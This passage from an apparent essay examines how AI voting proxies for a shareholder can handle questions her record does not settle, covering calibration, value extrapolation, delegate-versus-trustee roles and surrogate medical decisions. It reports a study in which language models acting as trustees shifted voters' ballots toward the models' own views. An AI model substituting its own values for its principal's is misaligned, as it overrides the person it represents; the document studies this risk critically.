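Suppose the shareholder votes on another 20 proposals that her proxy hasn't seen. For each one, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to her actual vote. To be right at least 90% of the time, the developer takes the 19th smallest score as a cutoff, 19 being 21 × 0.9 rounded up. Say this cutoff, q̂, is 0.6. On a new proposal the proxy keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q̂, or 0.4. If yes has 0.55 and no has 0.45, the set contains both and the proxy has reason to ask. If yes has 0.85, the set contains only yes. In general, for a tolerated error rate ε,

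P(her answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof relies on ranking the scores. If the new proposal is exchangeable with the 20 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 21 is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 21. The chance that it is among the lowest 19 is therefore 19/21, or about 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce larger sets.

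*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot built on this principle. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, its language model lists possible actions and scores them. The robot acts if the conformal set contains one action and asks a person for help if it contains several. It needed 10% to 24% less help than robots using other methods. Its options always included "an option not listed here", and a proxy could similarly include "she has no view".

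The robot's guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the 400 or so used for calibration. The voice proposal breaks that assumption because it is the only one of the 21 about consent, so its score is more likely than the others to be the worst. If the savings are large enough, the model may assign 0.85 to "yes" even if consent plays no part in its prediction, and the proxy will vote without asking the principal.

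Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose one proposal in 20 concerns employees. If a proxy's sets contain the right answer for 92% of the other proposals but only 52% of the employee proposals, they still contain it for 90% of proposals overall.

Statisticians have methods for milder cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This requires knowing how much more common each type of question has become, or estimating it from a large set of new questions without answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea to language models and also needs a large set of new questions. A proxy facing the first consent proposal has only one new question, and no calibration questions that resemble it. *Conformal prediction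 beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds how much coverage can be lost, but the bound is useful only when the new question differs slightly from the old ones.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that none of these extensions apply when changes are large and unknown. That leaves an online method, which adjusts as answers come in and guarantees coverage on average over a stream of questions. The shareholder's proxy could meet that guarantee even if its mistakes were concentrated on the new subjects.

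The guarantee can also fail when the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets calibrated for 90% coverage contained the right answer only 74% of the time after the model saw other agents agree on a wrong one. Among low-confidence questions that the method still covered, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Proxies that read each other's opinions before voting, as agents on a debate site do, would face the same risk.

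### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Most developers will try something simpler and use the model's own confidence. They can read it from token probabilities, the numbers a language model assigns to each possible next word or symbol, or prompt the model for it in words.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then separately decide whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted that later decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the providers of many leading models don't release them. A proxy that asks its principal only when its stated confidence is low may therefore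 be acting on the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than on its chance of being right.

A model's stated confidence can be quite reliable on ordinary material. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams, and the models' high-confidence answers were right more than 90% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as tasks got harder.

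Models' reported confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar material. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on facts local to particular cultures. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on questions that included some whose answers nobody could know. Several scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. These are factual questions, which at least have answers, and I see no reason to expect better calibration on values that a person has yet to work out.

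Predictions about individuals have the same weakness, at least without special training. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, used records from a Luxembourg news site where readers like or dislike each other's comments. A model with 8 billion parameters was given between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and predicted the next one correctly 54% of the time. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely indicated whether a prediction was correct. Predicting from the share of comments each reader had previously liked gave 59% accuracy and better calibration. A smaller version of the model was less accurate but less overconfident.

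Fine-tuning on other readers' reactions raised accuracy to 76% and cut the calibration error from 0.2 to 0.006. Still, average confidence was 66% on the wrong predictions and 78% on the right ones, so even a well-calibrated model's confidence can be a fairly poor guide to which predictions are wrong. The test readers were new to the model, but the site and the task were the same as in training. A proxy most needs its confidence to be reliable on unfamiliar data, which Schwager and colleagues describe as an open challenge.

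In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build digital twins of 88 survey workers. A twin answered a question when its token probability exceeded 75% and otherwise left it to the worker. The twins answered about half the questions, with an average confidence of 89%. These answers were off by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.47 for the twins' hidden guesses on the remaining questions. The threshold did separate easier questions from harder ones, but the confident answers were still off by about a point, on topics the twins had already seen the workers discuss.

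### Rewording the question and checking the record

A developer can also reword a question and see whether the answer changes. If the shareholder's file settles the voice proposal, the proxy should give the same answer whether the ballot reads "use existing call recordings" or "train AI on employees' voices". If the answer changes, it probably came from the wording rather than the file.

The best evidence for using agreement between answers to measure confidence comes from questions about tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) showed models the same table in several formats and compared their answers. Measuring confidence this way gave 45% to 63% lower calibration error than using the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence, for example, averaged 99.5%, but only 76% of its answers were right.

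Confidence scores can shift with wording. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), one method gave the correct answer a score of 0.59 when the model wrote "concave lens" and 0.82 when it wrote "concave". But a proxy can learn less from stable answers than from unstable ones. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that perfect agreement across repeated runs may be a sign of overconfidence, because people's survey answers vary. A model with a firm default will also give the same answer under every wording.

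A more direct test is to require the proxy, before voting, to find something the principal said or did that supports the answer. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that descriptions of users often lacked the facts needed to judge their preferences, a problem it calls persona sparsity. The model's accuracy exceeded 80% on the cases where it rated itself highly certain.

*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an audit that could serve as a template. The audit compares a known preference with a user's profile and labels the profile's support as specific, generalised, missing or contradicted, with a short quotation as evidence. A proxy could apply the same labels to each consideration behind a vote. On the voice proposal, it would label the support for cost as generalised and for consent as missing,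 even though it gave a number for its overall prediction.

Language models are good at producing reasons, so the developer should check that the quoted evidence actually affected the prediction, for example by deleting it and running the model again. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) specifies in advance which past answers enter each prediction and in which direction they push it. Its tests covered new people and new products, but only within a pricing task.

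The check can also raise false alarms. When Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether stated preferences implied that one option beat another, it often stopped searching too early and declared the two incomparable when a chain of those preferences connected them. A proxy with this fault would treat implied views as missing and ask its principal questions that it could already answer from her record.

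### How a default hides the gap

The linear model reported high uncertainty about the voice proposal because its starting variance for the consent weight was 1. A language model has already processed a great deal of text about employers and recordings. Suppose this text gives it a starting weight of −1 on consent, with a variance of only 1/21. The predictive variance for the voice proposal is then 2/21, which is twice that of a familiar proposal instead of 22 times. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty is gone, even though the shareholder has provided no evidence about consent.

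A starting distribution this narrow would be reasonable if people hardly differed about consent. Its width should match the spread of opinion among people like her. But digital twins tend to vary less than the people they represent, which suggests that proxies built on language models often start out too narrow and treat a typical answer as if it were hers.

A proxy can also hide a gap in its evidence by giving a definite answer where its principal may have no opinion. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that models avoided the neutral option, which respondents often use to signal that they have no opinion, on a question about vaccine safety. The models did not avoid the middle of every scale. On another question, they put 56% to 86% of respondents in the middle category, when only 38% had chosen it. Vaccine safety was a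 prominent issue at the time, so some of the neutral respondents may well have held a considered middle position.

If a model run without the principal's file gives the same answer as the proxy, either she is typical or the file contributed nothing, and the record check can help show which. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave models a person's actual personality scores instead of posts. GPT-4 turned these into consistent questionnaire answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. It could depart from its default when the evidence was explicit, so a proxy that never departs from its default may lack explicit evidence.

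Hiding a whole subject from the model tests both its accuracy and these alarms. If an alarm goes off as often for the shareholder's votes on familiar subjects as for votes on the hidden one, it is probably measuring noise.

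## Ways of extrapolating a person's values to a new question

If the shareholder's proxy notices that her record doesn't settle the voice proposal but votes anyway, it could copy her vote on the most similar past proposal, infer a principle from all her votes, look at what people like her think, or estimate what she would choose if she knew more. It could also mix these methods. Umberto Grandi's *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) describes an imaginary citizen's "voting avatar" that learns from the votes she casts herself each month, reads her emails, follows how other people are voting, and talks to her whenever it has made a wrong or debatable decision. But the methods rest on different assumptions and can give opposite answers on the voice proposal.

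### The nearest past decision

Copying the closest precedent is easy for the shareholder to check. The proxy shows her the old proposal next to the new one, and she can see whether they are closely related.

It is hard to tell which proposal is closest. If the proxy compares wording, the nearest of her 20 might be a request that a company publish its policy on AI. She supported that, so the proxy votes yes. If it compares the people affected, the nearest might be the outside audit of suppliers, which would have looked at how they treat their staff. She rejected that, so the proxy votes no. But she may have rejected the audit because it was expensive, and the main attraction of the voice proposal is its low cost. In that case, the proxy would copy her vote but go against her reason for it.

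Precedents also become less useful as the options become less alike. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that someone's choice between two films is fairly easy to predict, a choice between a film and a play is harder, and one between a film and cleaning the bathroom is probably harder still. People leave few records of choosing between such different things. The shareholder has often chosen between more disclosure and less, but never between saving money and letting workers control the use of their voices. Her nearest past decision is therefore a poor guide here, though it would be a good one for a cheap proposal to publish water use.

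### A principle behind the past decisions

A proxy could instead look for a principle that explains all the shareholder's votes. Every proposal she supported would have made a company publish something at modest cost, so perhaps she favours disclosure. Or she may favour whatever protects people with less power, since publishing information mostly helps small investors and the public, who don't already have it as managers do. Either principle, with an exception for anything expensive, fits all 20 of her ratings.

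The two principles come apart on the voice proposal if the company also promises to publish how it uses the recordings. They come apart on some other proposals too:

| Proposal | Favour disclosure | Protect people with less power |
|---|---|---|
| Publish lobbying spending | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an expensive supplier audit | No, because of cost | No, because of cost |
| Train AI on employees' voices and publish how | Yes | No |
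| Publish each warehouse worker's productivity score | Yes | No |
| Let workers appeal when software dismisses them | No view | Yes |

As with the weight on consent in the linear model, more ratings like the first 20 can't help. Call the disclosure principle D and the protection principle L, and suppose that whichever one she holds predicts her vote correctly 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

P(D | ratings) / P(L | ratings) = [P(D) / P(L)] × [P(ratings | D) / P(ratings | L)].

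The last fraction is 1 because D and L imply the same vote on every proposal she has rated, so the proxy's odds don't change. If it started 70% confident in D, its probability of a yes on the voice proposal is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If it started at 30%, it is 0.34. Her vote depends entirely on the starting odds, which a language model gets from its training text.

One rating of a different kind would shift those odds. Suppose the proxy asks her about publishing warehouse workers' productivity scores and she says no. That answer is nine times as likely under L as under D, so the proxy's confidence in D falls from 70% to about 21%. The probability it assigns to her saying yes to the voice proposal then falls from 0.66 to 0.26.

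She might have said no for a different reason, such as a belief in privacy. This hardly matters for the voice proposal, because privacy also counts against using the recordings. Before it votes, a proxy only has to distinguish between principles that would lead to different votes on the question at hand. The distinction between privacy and power will matter later, for instance if someone proposes publishing the chief executive's private travel. Asking her about software dismissals would help the proxy tell which principle she holds.

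The proxy may find some of this evidence without asking her. If she rated proposals on a scale, it could check whether she rated reports about low-paid staff higher than equally cheap reports about office buildings. It could also look in her messages for the reasons she gave at the time. Reasons are especially useful because a single sentence from her can rule out a principle that fits all her votes.

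She may well hold both principles. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, gave the voting agent in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* both a preference for transparency and a scepticism of concentrated power. If the shareholder is like him, the proxy needs to know how she would weigh the two principles against each other, as well as what explains her past votes, and she may never have had to decide between them.

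### People like her

If some other people have already voted on the question, a proxy can use their votes to guess how its principal would vote. Suppose 65% of small investors would let the company use the recordings. A proxy with no better information might vote yes, and if every small investor's proxy did the same, 65% of the proxies would be right about their principals.

The difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Half of the people who go through childbirth say it was miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural say so. A woman who hasn't ruled out declining one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, perhaps only 20% of investors who have worked in a call centre would allow the use of the recordings. If the proxy doesn't know where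 the shareholder has worked, 65% may still be the best available estimate, but most of the mistakes will affect former call-centre workers, who probably care more about the answer than anyone else.

Adding more of her own data narrows the group, but the system still needs one. Villiger uses the example of someone deciding whether to have a child. An AI system might know how many baby videos she watches, but it can't predict anything from this without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos will value parenthood more. That generalisation normally comes from data about other people. The system could try to build one from her own life instead, perhaps by checking whether she has tended to enjoy things more when she wrote warmly about them beforehand, but then none of the evidence would be about parenthood.

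Villiger presents this as a dilemma for choices that are new to a person. The available evidence is either other people's responses to the new thing or the person's own responses to other things. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reviews a long-running dispute among bioethicists about the same trade-off in predicting patients' wishes. Learning that the shareholder signed a petition about facial recognition wouldn't resolve the dilemma for her proxy. The proxy would still need a reason to think that people who sign such petitions, or she in particular, feel the same way about voices.

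A proxy can use both kinds of evidence. The dilemma is worst when they disagree, for example when investors with her background would vote yes but her votes on other subjects suggest she would side with the workers. No formula for combining them is neutral, so the developer will have to decide how much evidence about her is enough to outweigh evidence about people like her.

### Delegates and trustees

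Copying precedents, inferring principles and borrowing from similar people are all ways of working out what the shareholder would choose. A representative who tries to do what she would choose is a delegate, while one who does what they judge to be best for her is a trustee.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, just after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other new member had said that his will ought to be subservient to the voters'. Burke answered that voters' opinions should carry great weight, but that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to them "betrays, instead of serving you". He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgement, so the decision ought to follow the debate. Under binding instructions, "the determination precedes the discussion", and the people deciding may be 300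 miles from those who hear the arguments.

Burke's complaint that voters 300 miles away would decide without hearing the arguments is at least as good a reason for a proxy to consult the shareholder as for it to decide without her. The complaint does seem to fit unconsidered questions, because she has heard no debate about recorded voices and the proxy wouldn't be overruling an opinion. But distance kept eighteenth-century voters from hearing the arguments, and a proxy can put them in front of her in seconds.

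Burke also had duties that a personal proxy doesn't. He thought a member of Parliament should seek the good of the whole nation, even against Bristol's interests. A proxy that voted on that basis wouldn't be representing its shareholder. And Burke's constituents could get rid of him. According to an editor's note on his speech, he had caused so much discontent by acting against their wishes that he withdrew from the poll in 1780 and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

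*From Delegates to Trustees* compared the two roles in language models. Its researchers had GPT-4o write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each one. Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five were ones on which experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. As delegates, the models predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. A formula combined the scores for each outcome:

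U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

The trustee voted for the outcome with the higher U. A second version of the method used scores for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who manages staff at an arts organisation and cares for her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. The parameter α sets how the two time frames are weighted. At α = 0.5 they count equally and both votes score 62.5, so the trustee votes yes if the long term counts for more than half and no if it counts for less. The right weighting can't be determined from Maria's biography, so the trustee's vote depends on the α someone else chooses.

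The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt. On contested policies, putting the weight on the long term brought the votes closer to the model's own view. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Agreement rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican voters but fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

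On policies that experts agree on, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view in three of the four models. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini's votes moved away from the experts' view on average, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

The models' defaults already matched the experts on almost all of the five policies, so a model that moved back towards its default whenever it stopped predicting the voter would produce both results. This makes them weak evidence for using trustees where experts agree and delegates where they don't. To find out whether trustee reasoning adds any wisdom, someone would have to test it on policies where the default and the experts disagree.

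The voters were synthetic, so there was no way to check whether a delegate had predicted them correctly or a trustee had served them well. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow a voter's interests more closely. In this experiment, though, each company's larger model moved further towards its default on contested policies than its smaller one did.

The result is still a warning for a proxy facing a question its principal never considered. With little evidence of what the shareholder would choose, the proxy may instead estimate what would be good for her. That estimate depends on how much money, fairness and the long term matter, and if her file doesn't say, the model will fill in its own view. When nobody can determine a person's will, the UN's disability committee uses the best interpretation of their will and preferences, a standard closer to the delegate's role.

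### What she would want if she knew more

A trustee could also try to base its idea of the good on what the principal herself would want if she were better informed. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical proxy that knows a voter's political preferences "as well as you do (or better)". "Better" could mean knowing what the voter would want if she had more information.

Philosophers have developed the idea mostly as a theory of what is good for a person. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) imagines turning an ordinary person, A, into A+ by giving him full, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. According to the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), A's good depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want". In Railton's example, a sick traveller called Lonnie craves milk, unaware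 that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, stresses that on this account a person's good is a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, including his own.

The roundabout wording matters because A+ knows everything relevant and so has no wish to look anything up, while A may badly need to. A fully informed shareholder wouldn't bother to read the workers' evidence on the voice proposal, but she might well want her actual self to read it before anyone votes. A proxy that applied Railton's test properly could therefore conclude that it should ask her or wait instead of voting.

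The test works best when someone has clear aims and a mistaken belief. If the shareholder would support the voice proposal only because she wrongly thinks the recordings are anonymous, she would oppose it if she were better informed, and would probably thank the proxy for working that out.

Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Full information would have to include what it is like to live each of the lives open to a person. But people can appreciate a life only from a standpoint shaped by their own traits and concerns, and someone who can see the appeal of a monk's life may be unable to see the appeal of a politician's. There may be no single version of a person who could take in all this information. Even if there were, she might have changed so much that the original person would have no reason to follow her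 advice.

The voice proposal raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A developer could give a simulated shareholder "all the facts", but these would include what it is like to lose a job to a copy of your voice, and what it is like to run a small firm that will close unless it cuts costs. How vividly the developer describes each experience could easily decide the vote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, applied this line of thought to machines in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). The paper proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI acting for all of humanity, but it starts with what an individual wants. Suppose you pick box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Your decision is to take box A, but in a sense you want box B, and Yudkowsky called this your volition. Extrapolating it means asking what you would want if you knew more, thought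 faster and were more the person you wished to be.

Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong. "Spread" is how much the extrapolation's result could vary, "muddle" is conflict among a person's own wishes, and "distance" is how much explaining she would need before she agreed with the result. Nobody can measure these precisely, but the distinctions are useful for a proxy. Correcting the shareholder's belief that the recordings are anonymous involves little distance or spread. Guessing how she would come to weigh savings against consent involves a lot of muddle and probably a lot of spread.

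A developer could test for spread by giving the preference model the same facts in several orders, much like testing for sensitivity to wording. If the predicted vote changes, the proxy shouldn't claim to know what a better-informed shareholder would choose. An unchanged vote is weaker evidence that the proxy does know, as it is when only the wording varies.

### Choices that change the person

Some choices change the values a person would use to judge them. In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul called the experiences these choices lead to transformative. Such experiences can teach people something they could learn only through experience, and they can change what people care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the first kind of change with Paul's example of durian fruit, since other people's descriptions can't tell you what it tastes like or whether you will like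 it. Having a first child, Paul's main example, can bring both kinds of change.

Ordinary decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning, where the bettor gains $105 if the team wins. The expected gain is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. The calculation works because the bettor knows what the money is worth to her. Someone who has never had a child doesn't know what being a parent will be worth to her, and if parenthood changes her values, it isn't clear whether the calculation should use her old values or her new ones.

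Many philosophers think that Paul exaggerates. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can learn a good deal from green and red ones, and someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling knows something about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can say what the experience is like. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that people facing such decisions care about choosing by values they have assigned to the experience themselves, which these arguments don't address. Even if she is right, it isn't obvious that the same demand applies to a proxy, which always has to judge its principal's values from the outside. In a case like the mystery box, a proxy can borrow other people's valuation of the experience, as long as they all agree.

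Richard Pettigrew's answer to changing values is to treat a person's past, present and future selves a little like a group of people and take a weighted average of what they value. In a simplified case with only two selves, suppose a woman now rates a life with a child at 4 and a life without one at 7, but would rate the life with a child at 9 once she had it. If her future self gets weight w, having the child scores

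4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w,

and not having one scores 7, since in that case her values stay as they are. The child comes out ahead if w is more than 0.6. Paul objects that this treats her future self as a stranger, and that it assumes the 4 and the 9 are on the same scale. Villiger adds that no amount of data can tell an AI system what w should be, because how much future preferences should count is a moral question and not a prediction.

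Villiger also considers letting her talk to a digital twin that has simulated becoming a parent. He doubts that this would be better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like her, because the twin hasn't experienced parenthood.

A principal can settle part of the problem in advance by saying whether the proxy should follow her current values or the ones she holds later. In a case from Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and fears that wealth will change him. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to regard him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. She is in effect the young man's proxy against his older self. Many people wouldn't want to bind themselves like that, but a proxy meant to last for decades will need some instruction about which values to follow if the principal's change.

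Few shareholder votes are transformative, and the one on recorded voices almost certainly isn't. The problem is much more serious for proxies that might one day decide on medical treatment, careers or where to live.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Even if a proxy always predicted the vote its principal would have cast, some philosophers would object that she hadn't made the choice. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models acting as representatives treat people's preferences as static. Taking part in a decision gives a citizen the chance to change her mind as she discusses it with other people. A proxy that votes on her predicted preferences saves her the work of deciding but also removes that chance.

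Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), add an argument about control. A voter decides for herself how to weigh her preferences when she turns them into one vote, whereas an AI system that infers her preferences from her writing assigns the weights for her, in ways she can hardly inspect. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that this amounts to informed consent, or that it gives citizens an equal share of control over the state, even if the system captures more of what people think than a ballot does.

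The best reply is that appointing a proxy is itself a choice. The shareholder knows that she won't read hundreds of proposals next spring. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) considers whether people give up some of their agency when they use predictions of their own behaviour to decide what to do, and rejects a blanket ban on doing so. If she can legitimately take her own habits into account, she can decide that a proxy should vote because she wouldn't get round to it. The realistic alternative is usually that a fund manager votes her shares without knowing what she thinks, rather than that she studies the proposal and debates it with other investors. Lazar and Manuali themselves accept that AI proxies could do some things better than politicians.

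But the reply has limits. White also argues that the standards someone would follow if she were fully rational and strong-willed still matter to some degree, even when she knows she will fall short of them. So the shareholder still has some reason to read the important proposals, even if she predicts that she won't. Appointing a proxy also doesn't make every vote it casts an expression of her values. She can authorise it to vote on recorded voices without having a view about them.

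Ruth Chang's work on hard choices, which Villiger draws on, helps explain why this matters. Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, because they are good in such different ways. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy may be in this position. She can resolve the choice by committing to one, say by deciding to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others' health, and this gives her a reason she didn't have before. A proxy can't find that reason in her file, because it doesn't exist until she commits.

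Records of behaviour also hide such cases. Someone who commits to tennis when tennis and football are on a par will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had always preferred it. Villiger suggests that AI systems look instead for signs of parity: the values differ in kind, neither dominates the other, and the data fit several explanations equally well. The voice proposal shows all three. When these signs are present, a proxy could lay out the conflict for the shareholder and let her commit.

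If the proxy has permission to vote without her, it should at least record the vote as its own judgement and keep it out of the data from which it learns her values. Otherwise, the next time a company wants to use its workers' faces, the proxy will treat its own earlier vote as a close precedent set by her.

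## What medicine has learned from deciding for patients who cannot be asked

For decades, doctors and families have made the kind of decision the shareholder's proxy faces, usually with far more at stake. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when their treatment has to be chosen, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A surrogate, usually a partner or another close relative, then decides for them. Many of these patients never said what they would want, so their surrogates have to extrapolate. Researchers have measured how well they do it.

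### Instructions, inferences and best interests

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of standards for surrogates. A surrogate should first follow any wishes the patient expressed while she could still decide, ideally in an advance directive, a document that records which treatments she would accept or who should choose for her. If her wishes don't cover the situation, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, inferring what she would have chosen from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate acts in her best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want in her condition.

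The last two standards overlap. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that a person's preferences are also strong evidence of what is good for her. A surrogate who knows that a patient dreads dependence would have to consider that dread under either standard.

Advance directives could spare surrogates from guessing what a patient would want, but most people never write one, and those that exist are often vague or about a different situation. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) mentions two causes: people know little about the medical choices they may face, and some of those choices are distressing to think about.

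Even clear answers can leave doctors unsure what a patient would want. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, a Swiss survey, 58.6% of respondents wanted resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and 92.2% wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were at high risk of permanent mental incapacity. At least half must have given both answers. The answers are consistent, but both may apply to a patient whose heart stopped some minutes ago, and her doctors then have to guess which matters more to her. The shareholder's proxy has to make the same kind of guess about her wishes for low costs and for workers' consent.

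Instructions can also rest on mistaken beliefs. According to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, only 9.3% of older Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital has at most a 25% chance of leaving hospital alive. Those who knew this were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjusting for differences in health and background. Some people who asked for resuscitation would probably have refused it if they had been better informed.

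Despite these faults, Funer and Hempeler argue that an explicit instruction should outrank even a highly accurate prediction. Part of their argument comes from the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who hold that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes a directive is making a decision, much as she does when she signs a will, while a prediction only estimates what she would decide. Likewise, if the shareholder has told her proxy to oppose any new use of workers' recordings, it should vote no, even if a model trained on her messages predicts a 90% chance that she would vote yes. The proxy could still tell her about the discrepancy.

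### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate answered correctly, so they use hypothetical cases. They find someone well enough to answer, ask her whether she would want a ventilator after a severe stroke, for example, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* gives the totals as 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, with more than 90% of the scenarios about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

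Later work has found much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of decisions for people with cognitive impairment. In the studies that reported agreement as a simple percentage, it ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

The evidence that couples can fix this by talking is mixed but mostly discouraging. The 2006 review found that earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such conversations made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" but no more accurate. Training a proxy by chatting to it could have the same effect.

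Meier and colleagues also asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes "rather" or "very" well. On 11 questions about the end of life, such as the importance of staying mentally aware, they matched their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale an average of 5.1 times. They correctly judged whether their partner considered something important or unimportant 8.6 times. On three questions about treatment, they averaged 1.9 correct answers. Those who felt they knew more were more often right, but as a group they were much too confident. Earlier studies found that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient, rather like a language model falling back on its default.

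Percentages like these need a baseline, as they do for digital twins. A study of strokes with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows why. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have done slightly better. The study therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

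κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this scenario 97.5% of the surrogates said yes too, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and κ is only 0.18. Across all four scenarios the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but κ never rose above 0.18, and in one scenario it was slightly negative.

### Whether patients want accuracy

Many patients care at least as much about who decides as about getting the treatment they would have chosen, so relatives' 68% accuracy alone isn't a strong reason to replace them with something more accurate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that most patients want their loved ones to make these decisions. The preference is especially strong in marginalised groups, including African Americans, who are more likely to suspect that the health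 system limits the treatment they can get.

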